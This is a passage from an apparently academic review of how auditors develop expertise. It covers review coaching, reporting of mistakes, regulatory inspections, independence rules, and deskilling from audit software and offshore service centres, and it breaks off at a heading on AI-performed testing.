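A reviewer who finds an error can write, "Split this invoice between the two years." This is close to outcome feedback, because it gives the answer without the reason. The reviewer could instead ask, "Which months does this invoice cover, and how much of it belongs in this year's expenses?" This question takes longer to write but makes the preparer work out the reason, much as Earley's trainees did when they explained answers to themselves.

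*Coaching Today's Auditors* describes an experiment on when reviewers write notes that help the preparer develop. The researchers gave 132 audit seniors a junior auditor's search for unrecorded liabilities, which are bills that a company owes but has left out of its books. They had planted three errors in the work. The preparer had swapped the details of two invoices, failed to notice that an expense belonged to two periods, and left out a payment that was large enough to require testing. Two former audit managers then read each reviewer's notes and rated how much effort the reviewer had put into developing the preparer. No reviewer scored eight or more out of ten.

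The researchers told a random half of the seniors that the preparer was likely to return to the same audit next year. These seniors expected more personal benefit from coaching (6.83 out of 10, compared with 5.89 in the other half). Seniors who expected more benefit were keener for the preparer to gain from the review, and those who were keener wrote more helpful notes.

Reviewers who coached more also found more of the seeded errors. The researchers had thought coaching might distract reviewers from finding errors, but concluded that the two aims support each other. They may be right, but they did not randomly assign reviewers to coach. Careful reviewers may both write better notes and find more errors, and reviewers who found no errors had less to teach. The relationship was also modest, with a standardised coefficient of 0.35, which means that coaching accounted for about 12% of the variation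 in the number of errors found.

In practice, reviewers have little time or reason to coach. The researchers cite estimates that supervisors spend up to 30% of their time on review and about a fifth of that on coaching, which is less than two and a half hours in a 40-hour week, shared among everyone they supervise. They also cite evidence that people who were not on an audit the previous year charge about half of its hours. Because of this turnover, many reviewers will not benefit next year from what they teach, and many preparers will not see whether the same problem returns.

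How and when reviewers deliver their notes may matter too. Carrasco cites research in which managers did most of their reviews electronically, and seniors who expected to discuss their work face to face made better judgments about whether a company could stay in business, though they took longer. Carrasco also cites a study that found timely feedback increases effort. A preparer who receives a note three weeks later, while working for another client, may correct the file without remembering why the mistake had seemed reasonable.

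### When nothing comes back

Carrasco describes a 2015 interview study by Westermann, Bedard and Earley in which audit partners consistently attributed their technical knowledge to experience on the job and thought that today's beginners learn in much the same way. Partners know their own careers well, but they are the people for whom this way of learning worked best.

Davis and Solomon give an example of misleading feedback. An auditor judges a company's controls to be very reliable, so the auditor cuts back on detailed tests and relies on analytical procedures instead. If those procedures show nothing unusual, the result seems to confirm that the controls are good. But a weak procedure would often show nothing unusual even if the controls had failed.

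How much the auditor should conclude from finding nothing depends on the test. Let *p* be the chance that the account is materially misstated and *d* the chance that the test would reveal it. If the test never gives a false alarm, then:

*P(misstated | the test shows nothing) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)*

If *p* is 10% and the test would reveal 90% of misstatements, finding nothing reduces the chance of a misstatement to 1.1%. If the test would reveal only 40%, the chance is still 6.3%.

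In 100 such audits, about ten accounts would be misstated and the weaker test would reveal four of them. An auditor who treats the other 96 accounts as correct will believe that 4% of accounts are misstated when the true figure is 10%, and will feel justified in relying on the weaker test next time.

Davis and Solomon connect this problem to a model of skill by the psychologist John Anderson. Beginners follow rules they have memorised. With practice and feedback, they correct their mistakes and develop faster methods suited to the task, which they find harder to put into words. Davis and Solomon think that people who get no suitable feedback are unlikely to progress beyond the first stage, so an auditor without it could spend years judging controls and not become an expert.

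Auditors eventually get some feedback when a company has to correct its published accounts. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, studied American audits from a period when the public could not see which partner was in charge. After such a correction, firms replaced the partner on that audit and on other audits the partner led. This suggests that firms take these failures seriously even when clients may not know who was responsible. But a partner who has been replaced has no chance to do a better audit for that client.

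Evidence from Taiwan gives some reason to doubt that partners learn quickly from failure. In *Information in Financial Statement Misstatements at the Partner Level* (2018), misstatements at some of a partner's clients predicted misstatements at the partner's other clients a year later. But firms may give the same partners difficult clients year after year, which would produce this pattern even if the partners did learn. Misstatements also often take years to be discovered, so a partner might not have known about the first ones in time to learn from them.

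### Admitting a mistake

Auditors sometimes notice a mistake after the reviewers have finished. Reporting it would let the firm correct the file and colleagues learn from it, but could also embarrass the person who made the mistake and the supervisor who approved the work.

Gold and colleagues studied this choice with 198 auditors from one of the four largest firms in Germany, who had about ten months' experience on average. Each auditor imagined tidying up a file before the final quality check and discovering a mistake in the inventory workpapers. The audit team had found errors in a sample but not extended them correctly to the whole inventory. Correcting this raised the total overstatement of profit to €998,000, just below the materiality threshold of €1 million. The company's president wanted no adjustments unless they were essential, and the head of the audit office had asked for as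 few as possible.

The researchers randomly varied whether the mistake was mechanical (someone did the calculation wrongly) or conceptual (nobody did it), whether the participant or a colleague of the same rank had made it, and whether the office discussed mistakes openly or blamed people for them. The auditors then rated how likely they were to report the mistake.

They were more willing to report mistakes in an open office, and more willing to report their own mistakes than a colleague's. But neither difference appeared in every condition.

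| Comparison | Made a difference for | Made no clear difference for |
|---|---|---|
| Open office or blaming office | Mechanical mistakes; a colleague's mistakes | Conceptual mistakes; one's own mistakes |
| Own mistake or a colleague's | Mechanical mistakes; blaming offices | Conceptual mistakes; open offices |

Blame seems to do the most harm when an auditor finds a colleague's simple slip. The auditor may not want to get them punished for something so minor, although in this case the slip concealed a large overstatement.

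It is easier to say you would report a mistake than to report it, so the ratings may be too high. Office climate may also matter only in borderline cases. The researchers later told participants about a further €300,000 allowance for sampling uncertainty, which brought the total to nearly €1.3 million. Almost everyone then said they were very likely to report the problem, whatever the office climate.

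Interviews with practising auditors suggest that blame is a real concern. Gold, Wallage and van Dyck (2016), in *Learning from Errors*, asked 24 Dutch auditors about occasions when something had gone wrong at work. Most wanted more openness but saw little of it. One partner said that a firm had left a troublesome file in a cabinet for almost two years. Another described partners who take a problem away from the team and solve it alone, so the team never learns what happened. Auditors also paid little attention to mistakes that had not affected the audit opinion. Yet overlooking a document is the same mistake whether the document turns out to be harmless or to reveal a fraud.

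Firms used mistakes in their training, but mostly as anonymous or simplified cases. One large firm had also set up a panel where auditors could report a mistake and analyse its causes. The compliance department saw the list of reported mistakes but was not supposed to act on it, except in very serious cases. Auditors who hid a mistake would be in much more trouble if the department found out later.

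These findings are preliminary and come from a small group of 24 auditors, 14 of whom had volunteered. The researchers also began with a theory that favours openness. Much of the evidence that openness improves performance comes from other fields. Gold and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Edmondson in which the nursing teams that reported the most errors also performed best, so a team that reports many mistakes is not necessarily careless.

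### Inspections as feedback

Regulators' inspections give auditors a review by an outsider who has read the file, which their own firms cannot provide. The PCAOB reported that in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the auditors had given an opinion without enough evidence to support it, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest American firms, the 2024 figure was 20%. These rates do not describe audits in general, because the PCAOB chooses many of the audits it inspects for their risk, and a lack of evidence does not mean that the accounts were wrong. But inspectors see failures that a restatement might never reveal, and they see them sooner.

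The Dutch auditors nevertheless found inspections hard to learn from. Several feared them, and one partner said that anyone who welcomed a review as a chance to learn was "crazy". Another partner complained that if an auditor had documented only four of the five steps for testing an estimate, the inspector would call the evidence insufficient without considering whether the accounts as a whole were fair. On this account, auditors learn from inspections to document the fifth step, but not whether the estimate was any good. But partners have an obvious interest in criticising inspectors, and the missing step might have exposed a bad estimate.

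A manager said that the published inspection reports were too general for other firms to learn much from. Verdicts of the Dutch disciplinary court for auditors seem more useful because they concern particular cases. One manager's firm studied these verdicts and worked out which of its own audits they might affect.

Fear of inspections can also discourage auditors from trying new methods. Another manager thought analysing all of a client's data was much more thorough than sampling, but said auditors did not dare do it because they were unsure whether regulators would accept it.

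### Tacit knowledge

Auditors also learn things at work that no review note or inspection report covers, such as how to get a clear answer from a defensive finance director. In the audit studies, this tacit knowledge is about how to manage oneself, other people, and tasks that involve dealing with people. It is therefore different from technical skill that an expert can no longer put into words.

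In 1997, Tan and Libby studied tacit knowledge at one of the largest audit firms in Singapore. Managers with more tacit knowledge received better annual evaluations, but seniors and staff with more of it did not. This suggested that firms wanted technical skill from their juniors and valued tacit knowledge only once people had to manage others and deal with clients.

Two decades later, *The Role of Tacit Knowledge in Auditor Expertise and Human Capital Development* presented evidence that firms reward juniors for tacit knowledge too, first from a medium-sized Dutch firm. The researchers then studied junior auditors from American firms, including the four largest, to test whether the finding held elsewhere. To explain the change, they point out that juniors now work more with other people, such as when they discuss fraud risks in team meetings and ask managers open-ended questions. This is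 plausible, but nobody repeated the original study at the Singaporean firm, so some of the change may be a difference between firms or countries.

In the Dutch firm, juniors had more tacit knowledge when their supervisors had more, and the firm rewarded them more for it under such supervisors. Juniors with more tacit knowledge were also more committed to the firm, but only if their supervisors had plenty of it too. The researchers think these supervisors offer juniors better opportunities to learn. But the firm did not assign juniors to supervisors at random, so skilled supervisors may have attracted or chosen promising juniors. They may also have given higher marks to people who worked as they did.

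Tacit knowledge could help auditors find misstatements, since an auditor who handles people well may learn about a problem that nobody has written down. But supervisors who overestimate how many errors their subordinates catch may also misjudge which subordinates catch the most, so good evaluations are weak evidence that tacit knowledge helps auditors find misstatements.

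## Whether auditors' judgment depends on producing accounts

Audit managers judge their juniors' work, and the juniors judge accounts that a company's own staff prepared. Independence rules bar auditors from keeping the books they audit, but auditors may have learned to prepare accounts elsewhere. This division of work therefore doesn't show that someone who has never prepared accounts can judge them.

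### What the independence rules forbid

Under the rules of the American securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (2021), auditors lose their independence by "maintaining or preparing the audit client's accounting records", by preparing the statements that the client files with the Commission, or by creating the source data behind them. The ban applies both to the period the accounts cover and to the time the auditor works for the client. A firm that kept the appliance maker's books in March therefore cannot audit that year's accounts, even if it stopped before the company hired it as auditor. The only exception is for work whose results the audit is not expected to test, and it would be hard to argue that this includes a company's main accounting records.

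One of the Commission's concerns is that an accountant could end up "auditing his or her own work". The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), whose code many professional bodies use, calls this a self-review threat. IESBA's *Handbook of International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) defines it as the threat that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment" or of earlier work, including work by colleagues at the same firm.

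An accountant who misreads a contract might record a customer's $600,000 deposit as a sale. If the same person audits that entry, they may well misread the contract again, and if they notice the mistake, they have to admit it to the client. Auditing a colleague's work can also be a problem. In the German experiment on reporting mistakes, auditors in offices that blamed people for mistakes were less willing to report a colleague's mistake than their own.

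The international code is less strict for smaller clients. Audit firms may not keep the books of "public interest entities", which include listed companies and banks, with a narrow exception for the statutory accounts of some related companies. For other audit clients, they may do bookkeeping that is "routine or mechanical", meaning the client has made any necessary decisions and the work takes little or no professional judgment. For example, a firm could calculate depreciation once the client has decided how long its machines will last, or draft the financial statements from balances the client has approved. The firm must also deal with any remaining threat to its independence, such as by giving the bookkeeping to staff outside the audit team.

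In small practices, bookkeeping and auditing can be closely linked. *Case Study 1*, a teaching case from ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants, concerns a sole practitioner who also owns an advisory firm. The firm keeps the books of about ten of the practitioner's audit clients, and it is unclear whether the practitioner, who signed the audit reports, also approved the bookkeeping.

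The independence rules are weak evidence about expertise because they exist to protect the auditor's objectivity. They stop auditors from keeping the books of a company they audit, but an accountant can keep one company's books while auditing another's. The Commission also lets a client's former employees join the audit firm, as long as they have no part in auditing any period when they worked for the client.

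### The accounting auditors do themselves

Auditors first produce accounts as students, when they record invented transactions and draw up statements from them. Once they start work, this practice seems to matter less. Bonner lists four ways in which auditors learn which cues are relevant and how to weight them: university auditing courses, the firm's own training, doing the task and reviewing other people's attempts at it. She does not list preparing accounts, but she was writing about assessing risk, and students normally take accounting before auditing, so she may have taken bookkeeping for granted.

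Auditors also repeat some of the preparers' work. In a recalculation, they check the arithmetic. In a re-performance, they carry out for themselves a procedure that the company's staff have already done. Suppose the appliance maker's books show $812,000 in the bank, while the bank's own statement shows $850,000. A clerk explains the difference with $52,000 of cheques that suppliers have not yet cashed and $14,000 of deposits that the bank has not yet recorded:

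*850,000 − 52,000 + 14,000 = 812,000*

An auditor who only recalculates the reconciliation will find that the sum is right, but one who re-performs it will look for the $14,000 of deposits in the bank's records for the following days. If only $4,000 arrived, the books overstate cash by $10,000.

Auditing an estimate can be closer to the preparer's job, because auditing standards allow auditors to make their own estimate and compare it with management's. For example, if the appliance maker has set aside $1.5 million for customers who will not pay, the auditor can make a separate estimate from the age of the debts.

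| Age of the debt | Amount owed ($ million) | Share the auditor expects to lose | Expected loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet due | 30 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Up to 90 days late | 8 | 10% | 0.8 |
| More than 90 days late | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| *Total* | *42* | | *3.1* |

The $1.6 million gap is more than 5% of the company's $20 million profit, so the auditor will want management to explain or correct it. To find this gap, the auditor had to choose the age groups, find evidence for each loss rate and do the calculation, as the preparer did. The calculation is an audit test because management has already produced its own figure. If the company had asked its auditor for the $3.1 million and put it in the accounts, the auditor would have been testing its own number.

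When auditors find a misstatement, they often write the correcting entry. Under the code, "originating or changing journal entries" is management's responsibility, so the auditor proposes the entry and management decides whether to record it. But if a company accepts whatever its auditor proposes, the auditor is in practice preparing part of the accounts.

Technology has created a newer version of this problem. In November 2026 the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance for auditors who share findings from AI and other tools with the companies they audit. According to *FRC sets out independence risks* (Wraight, 2026), the guidance lists self-review among the threats to independence, and the risk arises when the work behind an insight was not part of the audit. Telling a company's board about weak controls, as auditing standards require, does not threaten independence. The guidance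 does not ban AI or add any requirements.

Auditors regularly practice parts of the preparer's job, although software and offshore staff now do some of this work. But auditors nearly always start from an answer that somebody else has produced. A preparer must decide whether each document needs an entry at all, and an auditor who works back from the recorded entries gets little practice at that. This could matter most for completeness errors, where a required entry was never made.

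### Accountants who have worked in companies

The most direct evidence would come from giving the same seeded errors to auditors who had once prepared accounts and to others who had not. The nearest experiment, reported in *The Effects of Domain Experience and Task Presentation Format on Accountants' Information*, compared accountants with different amounts of company experience, but on a task outside auditing. Vera-Muñoz, Kinney and Bonner (2001) asked 110 accountants to advise a shop in a condemned shopping mall on whether to leave at the end of this year or the next. To advise well, they had to identify six opportunity costs, the benefits the shop would give up by staying longer, such as the interest it could earn by selling its fittings sooner.

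The participants had spent an average of 78 months in management accounting, mostly in companies, and 62 months in public accounting (work for audit and accounting firms). The researchers gave a random half of them the shop's past earnings and the other half its past cash flows. Future cash flows were the right basis for the decision, so the earnings figures could lead participants to frame the problem badly.

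Both kinds of experience were associated with choosing the right basis. Of the people with at least five years in public accounting, 88% compared future cash flows, against 58% of those with less. But public accounting experience did not help people find more of the costs. For the 76 people who compared future cash flows, the table shows how many of the six costs they found.

| Management accounting experience | Less than five years in public accounting | Five years or more in public accounting |
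|---|---|---|
| Less than five years | 2.71 (17 people) | 2.90 (21 people) |
| Five years or more | 3.87 (23 people) | 3.20 (15 people) |

A lack of basic knowledge probably wasn't the problem, since participants averaged 5.1 out of 6 on a test of opportunity costs. Vera-Muñoz and colleagues think management accountants had learned rules for particular situations, such as which interest rate to use when comparing payments in different years. They had learned these rules from planning, budgeting and managing cash.

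The company accountants did better at a task that resembled their own jobs, as research on task-specific knowledge would predict. This does not show that company experience makes better auditors. By the same reasoning, former preparers should have an advantage with errors they have dealt with at work, but not in choosing a sample. Many of the participants were controllers and finance chiefs whose duties were mainly planning and forecasting, so even the company group may have included few people who made entries every day. The participants were also not randomly assigned to their careers, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

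People who have worked both as auditors and in companies tend to think the company work taught them something. The Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada describes research with former auditors who now work in companies and deal with the companies' auditors. They thought they understood the business and its accounting system far better than an outsider could, and some said the move had shown them "how little ground-level auditors know".

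These former auditors may be right about the auditors they meet, but much of what they have learned is specific to one company, such as whom to ask for a document, and they could not use most of it when auditing another. One of them also claimed to understand the work better than the senior in charge, but the reason given was more experience of auditing, not of preparing accounts. The research covers people who left auditing, so it cannot show whether anyone finds more misstatements after returning.

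None of these studies isolates how having prepared accounts affects an auditor's ability to find misstatements, and perhaps no study does. Any answer therefore rests on indirect evidence and on arguments about what the work involves.

### Why an auditor may need to have made the entries

To diagnose an error, an auditor needs to know what each possible error does to the accounts and how often it occurs. Nelson's 1993 experiment, which Bonner and colleagues list among the studies of individual error frequencies, examined how frequency and accounting knowledge together affect diagnosis. Bayes' rule requires both the base rate of each error, P(*E*), which experience can supply, and the probability of seeing the observed ratios if that error has occurred, P(*R* | *E*), which accounting knowledge supplies.

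Suppose one error is four times as common as another, but would produce the ratios an auditor sees only one time in 20, while the rarer error would always produce them. The odds of the common error against the rarer one are then 4 × 1/20 to 1, or 1 to 5, which gives the common error a probability of 17%. An auditor who knows the frequencies but not how the entries work might think both errors fit the ratios equally well, and so put its probability at 80%.

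This shows that auditors need to know how entries work, but they might learn that by reading. The argument for practice is that readers of a finished account can't see the choices behind it. Suppose the appliance maker rents a warehouse for $1 million a year on a three-year lease, with an option to stay for two more. At 5% interest, three yearly payments are worth $2.72 million today and five are worth $4.33 million. The company should count the extra years if it is reasonably certain to stay.

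If the company records a liability of $2.72 million, an auditor who recalculates it will find the arithmetic correct. Someone building the schedule from the contract would have had to decide how many years to count, and so would probably have noticed the option. An auditor who has built several such schedules knows that this choice has to be made, even when the schedule under review doesn't mention it.

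Practice in producing accounts should be most valuable when a rule is new. When Singapore's lease standard changed in 2019, auditors had few past errors to learn from and had to work out the correct entries before they could recognise wrong ones. Similarly, researchers attributed some partners' failure to detect real frauds to gaps in accounting knowledge, even though the partners knew plenty about deception.

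### Why diagnosis may be a separate skill

However, researchers have taught novices to diagnose errors without having them keep a company's books. The novices took a short course of ratio problems with explanations, which should have helped little if preparing accounts were the main source of the skill. A trainee could also learn about the hidden choice in a lease from a list of questions to ask, or from one worked example in which somebody overlooked it.

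Preparing accounts gives people little practice at several things that auditors must do, such as deciding which of 6,000 invoices to test and when they have enough evidence to stop. It may not make people good at spotting wrong entries either. Auditors in the American and Norwegian samples attributed more than half of the misstatements to problems with staff whose job was to make entries. This evidence is unfair to preparers, though, because the records leave out the mistakes they caught themselves.

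Experience preparing accounts could also make some errors harder to see. Someone who spent five years recording sales on the day the goods were shipped may not think to ask whether the customer had accepted them. Vera-Muñoz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people with formal accounting training tended to apply financial reporting rules to an opportunity-cost problem, where those rules did not fit. A former preparer might similarly mistake a former employer's habits for the rules. No one seems to have tested this on misstatements.

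The case that diagnosis is a separate skill has a large gap because the novices in these experiments already knew some accounting. Researchers have not shown that people can learn diagnosis without any practice in producing accounts. The question is hard to study within the profession because almost all auditors have written entries at some point.

Many auditors join a firm straight from university and become managers or partners without ever working in a company's accounts department, so years of preparing accounts are evidently not necessary to reach the profession's usual standard. But reviewers at that standard rarely find more than half of the errors planted in experiments, so they could still improve considerably, and experience preparing accounts might help.

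## When software or offshore staff do the routine audit work

Auditors have usually spent their first years doing audit tests before reviewing anyone else's, even if they have never prepared a company's accounts. Firms now give some of that testing to software or to cheaper staff in service centres, which may be on another continent. The auditors on the engagement still have to judge the results. A few researchers have measured how handing over this work affects auditors' knowledge, mostly by comparing people who also differ in other ways.

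### The theory of technology dominance

Much of this research starts from the theory of technology dominance, which Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published in 1998. In the 1980s, the large accounting firms had expected "expert systems", programs that store specialists' knowledge and give advice, to cut labour costs and spread scarce expertise. A decade later the firms had almost abandoned these systems, and Arnold and Sutton wanted to explain why. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) lists the theory's eight original propositions and extends them.

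Four of the propositions concern reliance, which means letting a system's advice influence one's own decision:

*reliance = f(task experience, task complexity, familiarity with the system, cognitive fit)*

Cognitive fit is how closely a program's way of solving a problem matches an expert's. Suppose a program recommends how much the appliance maker should set aside for customers who will not pay. A first-year auditor will probably accept the figure, having no other way to reach one. A manager will use the program only if the estimate is difficult, the program is familiar, and it reaches its figure roughly as the manager would.

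The other four propositions are about the effects of relying on such a system. Novices who rely on an expert-level system run a greater risk of poor decisions, because they cannot tell whether they have given it the right information or whether its advice is reasonable. Experts make better decisions with such a system than without it. Auditors who keep using one lose skill at the tasks it covers. If a whole profession uses such systems for long enough, its knowledge grows more slowly. The last prediction is very hard to test, since it is unclear how anyone would know that a field had stopped advancing, and none of the studies below tests it.

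Two studies give some support to the predictions about decisions. Sutton and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which a system made novices' judgments about insolvent companies more biased and experts' judgments less biased. In a 2011 study by Seow, some people assessed a company's controls by answering a system's list of questions, while others had a similar list but could write down strengths and weaknesses freely. Those who had to answer the questions missed more of the weaknesses that the list left out.

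Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) explain in *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* that deskilling can happen in two ways. Experienced people can lose a skill they no longer use, and new people may never develop it. Both groups would do badly without the software, so a single test cannot show whether someone lost the skill or never had it.

### Software that prescribes the steps

The large firms' audit software does much more than store workpapers. In *Audit support systems and decision aids* (2007), Dowling and Leech studied the systems at five international firms and defined a system's restrictiveness as, roughly, how far it limits an auditor's choice of what to do and in what order. For *A big 4 firm's use of information technology* (2014), they interviewed auditors at a firm that had introduced a new system in response to stricter regulation. Reviewers complained that they could not concentrate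 on high-risk areas because the system made them sign off every minor workpaper first. New auditors thought the system made them better than their predecessors, while experienced colleagues doubted that the newcomers could do the work without it.

Researchers have to test people without the software to find out who is right. Glover, Prawitt and Spilker (1997), in *The Influence of Decision Aids on User Behavior*, studied how a structured aid affects learning on the job and whether people rely on an aid even when they know it omits something relevant. McCall, Arnold and Sutton (2008) tested learning directly by having one group of novices learn an accounting topic with software that made information easy to look up, while another group searched printed materials. The software group did better on projects while they had the software. Several weeks later, when neither group could look anything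 up, the software group remembered less and performed worse.

That experiment lasted only weeks, but Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, studied auditors at three international firms who had used their firm's system for years. They averaged about six years' experience, according to Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* Without the software, each auditor listed the main business risks common to clients in an industry they knew. For makers of kitchen appliances, these might include the price of steel and dependence on one large retailer. Auditors whose usual software gave little decision support listed more relevant risks.

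This is what the theory predicts, and these auditors probably never developed the skills, since many of them would have used such software from early in their careers. But listing risks measures only declarative knowledge, meaning facts a person can state. An auditor who is used to prompts may recognise a risk immediately without being able to recall it unaided. Being unable to recall it may not matter much unless a client faces a risk that the software leaves out.

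The main alternative explanation is that the firms differed in more than their software. Dowling and colleagues compared auditors by the kind of system their firm had chosen, rather than assigning auditors to systems at random, and a firm that wants everyone to follow one method may also recruit and train differently. Testing more auditors from the same three firms would not separate the effect of the software from these other differences.

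Firms with structured methods seem to organise work differently. *Staffing Assignments for Judgment-Oriented Audit Tasks* (Prawitt, 1995) reports an experiment in which managers at such firms gave judgment tasks to less experienced auditors than managers at other firms did, and also chose less experienced reviewers. Juniors at structured firms may therefore practise judgment earlier, but under supervisors who know less. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

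A 2012 study by Stuart and Prawitt suggests that the firms' methods may matter. As Arnold and colleagues summarise it, auditors from a highly formalised firm did as well as those from a less formalised one on two simple tasks, but significantly worse on two complex tasks. Their results on the simple tasks are some evidence that the formalised firm hadn't just hired weaker people. But the study compared only two firms, and weaker people may do worse only on complex tasks.

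Interviews suggest the same thing. Axelsen had conducted 59 interviews with senior auditors by April 2011 for a project on such software (*The Effects Of Continued Use Of Intelligent Decision Aids Upon Auditor Knowledge*, 2011). The project's findings, in *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge* (2012), link lower knowledge to how much routine work the software does, how dependent the auditor is on it and how long the auditor has used it. These are opinions, and senior people in many professions think that juniors know less than juniors used to. Junior auditors' own accounts are harder to dismiss. They told Stensjö (2020) that they didn't really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks.

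### Accountants who could no longer do the task

The most detailed account of a lost skill is about accountants who keep companies' books, not auditors. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a firm in northern Europe, which they call AccComp, that has nearly 1,000 employees and does the accounts of client companies. They held 25 interviews with 16 people, including two at a software supplier and one at a trade association. They had come to ask about automation in general and were surprised when experienced accountants said they were struggling to account for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery.

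Accounting rules and tax rules spread the cost of an asset differently. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and expects it to last ten years. It records a cost of €10,000 a year in its accounts, but the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year, which is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years, it has deducted €23,750 more for tax than it has recorded in its accounts. Somebody has to track this difference for every asset, and a mistake that goes uncorrected for several years is hard to trace.

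Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought a specialised program, which the researchers call FAMSyst. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the figures and produced a report that looked like the tax office's own form. The supplier updated the program when the law changed. The tax office had often asked about errors and unclear items, but it rarely did after the firm began using the program.

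The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports. As they came to trust the program, they gradually stopped doing three things that had kept them competent.

| What the accountants still needed to do | What happened while they had the software |
|---|---|
| Understand how the program reached its figures | They rarely opened the feature that explained its calculations |
| Keep up with the tax rules | One accountant went to outside training and passed on the lessons, and a colleague often stopped listening |
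| Check the reports | They sent them to the tax office without further examination, and one copied the program's suggested answers to the office's questions |

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle. People can make a tedious task easier by getting better at it, which takes time, or by letting software do it, which works at once. If they choose the software and stop paying attention, they lose skill. The task then becomes harder to do by hand, so they need the software even more.

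### Why nobody noticed

While the software worked, the reports showed how good the software was and almost nothing about the accountants. Suppose a firm sends out *N* reports a year, a share *e* of them contain an error before anyone checks, and the accountants catch a share *s* of those. Then:

*reports sent out with an error = N·e·(1 − s)*

Suppose a firm prepares 1,000 reports a year with a program that gets one in 1,000 wrong. If its accountants' ability to catch errors falls from 60% to 10%, the expected number of wrong reports it issues rises from 0.4 to 0.9 a year, which nobody would notice. If the firm went back to manual work and 10% of the drafts contained an error, the same loss of skill would raise the number from 40 to 90.

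AccComp's managers also had no other measure of skill. They had made one accountant responsible for keeping colleagues up to date, but they only encouraged the others to attend outside training and never tested what they knew. The team leader, whom the researchers call John, said all was well as long as they had the program. Sue, the researchers' name for an experienced accountant, insisted there had been no danger because the program worked.

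### After the software went

In 2015, AccComp's managers replaced several programs with one central accounting system to make the firm's software more uniform. They did not realise how much the accountants depended on FAMSyst. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to manage depreciation in spreadsheets. The colleague responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date was unhappy with the decision and soon left.

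Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. FAMSyst had done this automatically, and one accountant said they had hardly known it should be done. AccComp had to pay for help from the program's supplier, whose consultants traced the missing amounts. This was a completeness error, so checking the entries already in the books would not have revealed it.

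The accountants then relearned the task. They studied old client files in FAMSyst and tried to work out from the spreadsheets how the software had reached its figures. They also read the law and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm held workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and told the accountants to write manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

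This evidence rests on what people remembered and were willing to say. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after the seven years with FAMSyst. They also wanted their automation back, so they had a reason to stress how hard the work was without it. Two of them had joined around the time the program arrived and had never learned the difficult parts of the task, so they could not have lost those skills. Any firm that changes systems may also overlook a step that the old system did automatically. But Sue, who had been at AccComp since long before 2008, also felt unsure how to do the work.

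The case therefore supports the prediction of deskilling, probably by both routes. Sutton and colleagues write that the staff's knowledge had fallen to the level of "advanced novices", a more precise claim than interviews can support. The case also fits the propositions about reliance, since even experienced accountants relied on a familiar program for a complicated task. It fits less well with the prediction that novices make worse decisions with an expert-level system. Everyone's reports seem to have improved while FAMSyst was running, and the harm came when the firm removed it.

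The most important finding for people who review accounts is that the accountants had stopped checking. The interviewees remembered no mistakes by the program, so the case cannot show whether they would have caught one.

FAMSyst could explain its calculations, so a lack of explanations was not the problem. Arnold and colleagues tested whether software teaches more when it displays explanations automatically. Over three days of training, 67 novice accountants worked through six re-enacted client cases with one of four versions of a program. Some versions automatically displayed explanations suited to how much the user had learned so far, while others left users to open them. Some versions arranged the information on the screen the way experts group it. Both features brought the novices' grouping of the information closer to the experts'. But everyone used the software, so the experiment does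 not show whether any version taught as much as doing the work by hand.

### Routine tests done elsewhere

Audit firms also send routine work to staff in other countries. The theory of technology dominance is about intelligent systems, so it does not strictly cover offshore staff, but here too the auditors on the engagement have to judge work that they no longer do.

According to Carrasco, the tasks that service centres take on include sending out confirmation letters, checking the prices of investments, recalculating figures and making sure that the numbers in the financial statements agree with one another. In 2011, people at large firms estimated that the centres did about 5% of the hours on American audits and expected the share to reach 8% to 10%. For British audits, the estimate was as high as 20%. An official at the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, worried that new auditors were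 missing "basic blocking and tackling". The PCAOB has considered using the centres' share of the work as an indicator of audit quality.

In a 2012 study by Daugherty, Dickins and Fennema, partners at large firms agreed that service centres change what they expect of new auditors. Recruits need more technical and supervisory skill from the start, because the centres now do the easiest work. Yet earlier recruits acquired much of their technical skill by doing that work.

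Few experiments have studied this. Carrasco describes one by Downey (2013), in which a service centre did part of a test and a new auditor finished it. New auditors performed worse when they completed only part of the task than when they did all of it. This may have more to do with motivation than with knowledge, because people often care less about a task when they see only part of it. The study measured how well the auditors did the task, so it does not show whether they learned less from it.

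Carrasco's own experiment found little difference between students who had first carried out tests and those who had first reviewed them. As a direct measure of knowledge, the students also answered the same ten questions about investments before and after the session, and their scores did not change significantly. This is unsurprising, since the first task took an average of 23 minutes, while a new auditor might once have spent months on such work.

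The two groups also differed slightly at the start. The students who would carry out the tests averaged 16.1 points out of 20, compared with 14.8 for those who would review them (p = 0.07), and had about two and a half more weeks of audit experience. Carrasco reports that adjusting for these differences does not change the conclusions, but the adjusted result for mechanical errors is weaker. Some of the small advantage of carrying out the tests may therefore come from what those students already knew.

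Neither experiment followed auditors long enough to show the effects of years without routine practice. New auditors whose firms use service centres also spend the freed hours on other work, often harder tasks that their predecessors did not see until later. They could become better reviewers than their predecessors if someone explains their mistakes on those tasks. But the explanations may be worse if the person reviewing their work never did the routine tests either.

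## Audits in which AI does the testing and people review it

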